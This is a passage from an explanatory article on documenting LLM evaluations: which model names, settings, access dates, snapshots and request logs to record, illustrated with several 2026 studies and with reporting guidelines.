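Companies hide some settings, so even a careful tester can't complete every entry. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) came close in *How Reliable Are Large Language Models for Soil Organic Carbon Assessment?*, which tested seven models from six companies on data from 308 Australian paddocks. The models had to estimate how much carbon the soil contained, calculate carbon stocks and decide which of two paddocks had more carbon.

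For every model, the paper gives the exact name used in the API request, the reasoning setting and the token limit. The researchers sent each question as a separate API call, with no tools, retrieval or earlier conversation. They collected the answers between 29 September and 5 October 2026, and planned 20 answers to each question, or 145,040 in total. They repeated requests that failed for technical reasons, but never repeated one because the answer was wrong.

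Even so, they note that "provider-side versions could not be independently verified". They know they requested `gpt-5.6-sol`, but not whether OpenAI changed the model behind that name during the week.

Some settings that look the same in the paper's table had different effects across models. Every model had a limit of 1,024 tokens, but companies count tokens differently, and Gemini's reasoning counted toward its limit. Five models ran with reasoning off, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 ran at low effort because their APIs had no lower setting.

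These gaps matter more for some conclusions than for others. Six of the seven models calculated carbon stocks very accurately when the inputs used the equation's own units, but less accurately when the same quantities came in other units. Because the researchers interleaved their requests, this drop in accuracy is fairly reliable even if a model changed during the week. A small difference between two models is less reliable because their token limits and reasoning settings were not equivalent.

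The results also apply only to models without tools. A model that could run Python might convert the units correctly. The researchers present their results as a baseline for testing such models.

Testers can handle hidden settings by writing "not shown" and keeping whatever evidence they have:

- **Screenshots** of the plan page, model menu and settings, taken before and after the test, show which options the tester selected. They can't prove which model answered.
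- **Transcripts** preserve the answers and any programs or limit notices that the app displayed. A saved copy is safer than a link, which may stop working.
- **Request logs** from the API contain the model name, settings, instructions and tools that the tester requested. They don't prove what the company ran.

Marks and Vollberg (2026) provide an example of such an archive in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, a study of how models rate gains and losses of money. They published their prompts, a completed GUIDE-LLM form, and the model's raw response for every trial that produced a usable value. They used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many suppliers, and acknowledge that its routing and the models' numerical precision can vary. The archive can't remove that uncertainty, but other researchers can use it to check how they turned each response into a number.

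Sometimes the evaluator withholds details because publishing them could help an attacker or a competitor. Reed and colleagues recommend that developers share the full details with an independent third party, which can confirm publicly that the testing followed good practice. Readers would still have to trust the third party, but that is better than relying on the developer alone.

### Products that change before publication

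A company may withdraw a model or change a plan before a study appears, or even while the study is running. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) used GPT-4o to write explanations of charts for a validation study with 63 people, then GPT-5.6 Sol for the main study with 128. Its completed GUIDE-LLM form names the model used at each stage, so readers won't assume that the validation covered the newer one.

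The form also shows why a model name may need a date. The API name for the first stage was `chatgpt-4o-latest`, an alias that a company can point to a newer version. The researchers add that they used the 27 March 2025 snapshot and had access from March to June. Without the snapshot date, the alias could refer to several versions. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) likewise gives its access dates and warns that API aliases may change.

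A dated result stays true after the product changes. If GPT-6 at High in ChatGPT Plus answered 78% of 120 questions correctly in early December 2026, that is still true after a new model arrives in January, but it's a poor guide to what a subscriber would get then. The broader claim that "ChatGPT gets 78% of spreadsheet questions right" could be out of date before the study is published.

A good record also lets others repeat the test on the new product. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes the most meaningful replication for language models as independent teams running the same specification on other models or later versions. With the original files, prompts and grading rules, a team could run the 120 spreadsheet questions on the January model. If the score rose to 90%, the team could check whether the app now handled files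 differently before attributing the gain to the model.

### The work of keeping a record

Full records take time to complete, and researchers have often ignored earlier reporting forms. Reuel and colleagues argue that checklists take a lot of attention and make teams enter the same information repeatedly. Their own system collects details from existing sources automatically and lets people publish records with missing fields.

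Keeping detailed records takes little work when tests run through the API, because the script that sends the questions can also save every request and response. Marks and Vollberg spent about $70 on API access for two studies of ten models, so a detailed archive doesn't require a large budget.

In a chat app, the tester has to make most of the record by hand. But the plan, route, effort level, instructions and memory setting usually stay the same throughout a test, so the tester can write them down once. For each answer, they need to check only the time, the tools used and any limit notice, and the saved chat may already show which tools ran.

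*Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), a guide for political and social scientists, recommends giving the exact models, dates, access route, settings and prompts in the main text if possible. A summary of other models and prompts the researchers tried can go in a supplement, so that readers can tell whether the reported score was the best of several.

The amount of detail can depend on the study. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) separates requirements from recommendations and adds items that apply only to certain studies, such as those using agents. By the same logic, a test of short text questions doesn't need to report how files reached the model. A comparison of free and paid plans should state the plan, menu label, effort level and dates in the main text, even in a newspaper article that has only two sentences for its methods.
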